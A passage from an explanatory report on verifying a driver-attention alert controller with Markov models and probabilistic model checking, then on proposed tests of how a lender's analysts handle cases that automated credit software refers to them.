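To design the controller, Calinescu and colleagues model the driver as a continuous-time Markov chain. The driver moves randomly between levels of attention, at rates that depend only on the current level, the active alerts and the car's speed.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a driver is either attentive or inattentive. The driver becomes inattentive after 10 minutes on average, then recovers after 5 minutes without an alert or 1 minute with one. Over a four-hour drive, the driver is inattentive for about 80 minutes without alerts and 22 minutes with them. The alerts reduce the risk, but they annoy the driver for those 22 minutes.

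The published example has three levels of driver attention, two alerts that can each be on or off, and two speeds. The alerts and speeds combine into eight possible settings. For each current setting, the controller needs one rule for a semi-attentive driver and another for an inattentive one. Each of these 16 rules has eight options, so there are 8^16, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers.

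A search program generates candidate controllers and repeatedly combines the better ones. For each candidate, software called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected risk, annoyance and progress over a four-hour journey. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer. It produced a set of controllers with different compromises, so a carmaker could accept more annoyance or a slower journey in return for less risk. The search may miss a better controller, but the values calculated for each one it finds are precise.

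Those values apply to the model, not to real drivers. Calinescu and colleagues say the driver's rates are much harder to determine than the controller's timing, and suggest estimating them from earlier studies, experiments and cars in use. In the simplified example, if people got used to the alert and took 3 minutes to recover instead of 1, they would be inattentive for 55 minutes instead of 22. The original calculation would still be correct for the numbers it used, but it would greatly underestimate the risk.

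The model also leaves out how long the driver has been at the wheel. In the model, an attentive driver is as likely to lose attention in the next minute after five minutes of driving as after three hours, unless the designers add fatigue. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using formal methods with caution and combining them with tests, because every model simplifies the system and its surroundings.

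In 2021, Calinescu and colleagues were still connecting the neural network to the rest of the system. They argued that the network's errors were acceptable because the car could stop safely by itself. They planned to evaluate the complete system in a driving simulator, but they don't seem to have published any results.

### Equivalent tests for a lender

A lender can ask the same three questions about a referral. Second reviews are an established practice. The other tests here are proposals, although some lenders may already use versions of them.

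| Test | What it checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Invented applications near the limits | Whether the software refers the right cases | Proposal, adapted from SACE |
| Random checks of automatic decisions | Whether the software missed cases it should have referred | Proposal |
| Cases with known answers | Whether analysts notice problems | Proposal, based on catch trials |
| Independent second reviews | Whether analysts agree | Second reviews are established; hiding the first decision is a proposal |
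| An application that nobody opens | What happens if no analyst responds | Proposal |
| A simulated surge | Whether the lender has enough analysts | Proposal |

Lending software is much easier to test than a car. A computer could run a million invented applications through a simple scorecard in minutes and record which ones it refers to a person. The lender could include an application with an extra zero in the income, or one from a student who earns 4,000 a month. This tests whether the software follows its referral rules, but not whether the rules are right.

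Random checks of real automatic decisions can help estimate how many should have been referred to a person. If analysts examine 300 and find none that needed a referral, the true share is probably below 1%. For a lender that makes 10,000 automatic decisions a month, this could still mean up to 100 missed cases a month. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals, because wrongly refused applicants never appear in the default figures.

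In a catch trial, a supervisor could plant among the referrals an invented application with a clear error, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income, to test whether the analyst reads the file. This is fairer than planting an old application and judging the analyst by its known outcome, because an applicant with a 5% risk of default may be worth approving even if she later defaults. But the analyst can't phone an invented applicant, so the trial doesn't test how the analyst gathers information.

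Measuring an error rate this way is slow. If an analyst makes mistakes in about 15% of cases, a supervisor needs about 196 planted files to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. An analyst who receives 14.4 referrals a day, one in 20 of them a test, would take more than a year to review that many. A lender could get a result sooner by combining several analysts' files, but one analyst's poor results might not show in the average.

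In an independent second review, another analyst decides the same case without seeing the first decision. If two analysts are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 74.5% of cases. Much higher agreement could mean they are more accurate or share a prejudice. Second reviews therefore measure consistency, and the lender still needs evidence of what happened to the loans.

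An application that nobody opens is the lending equivalent of a driver who doesn't respond. A tester can leave a made-up application in the queue until its deadline and check that the system alerts a supervisor. The test fails if the software approves or refuses the application by itself.

A surge test checks how the whole team handles a sudden rise in referrals. Suppose two underwriters can review 32 applications a day and normally receive 28.8, which keeps them busy 90% of the time. A factory closure then raises referrals to 60 a day for five days, leaving a backlog of 140 applications. When referrals return to normal, the team can clear only 3.2 extra applications a day, so the backlog lasts another 44 working days. If the team normally received 24 applications a day, it would clear the same backlog in about 18.

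This calculation assumes that the underwriters stay equally fast and careful throughout. To check this, the lender could run a drill using copies of old applications, plant errors in some, and see whether the underwriters miss more errors as the queue grows. The drill should simulate a surge much larger than any the lender has experienced, because a process that copes with small surges can still fail in a large one, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.
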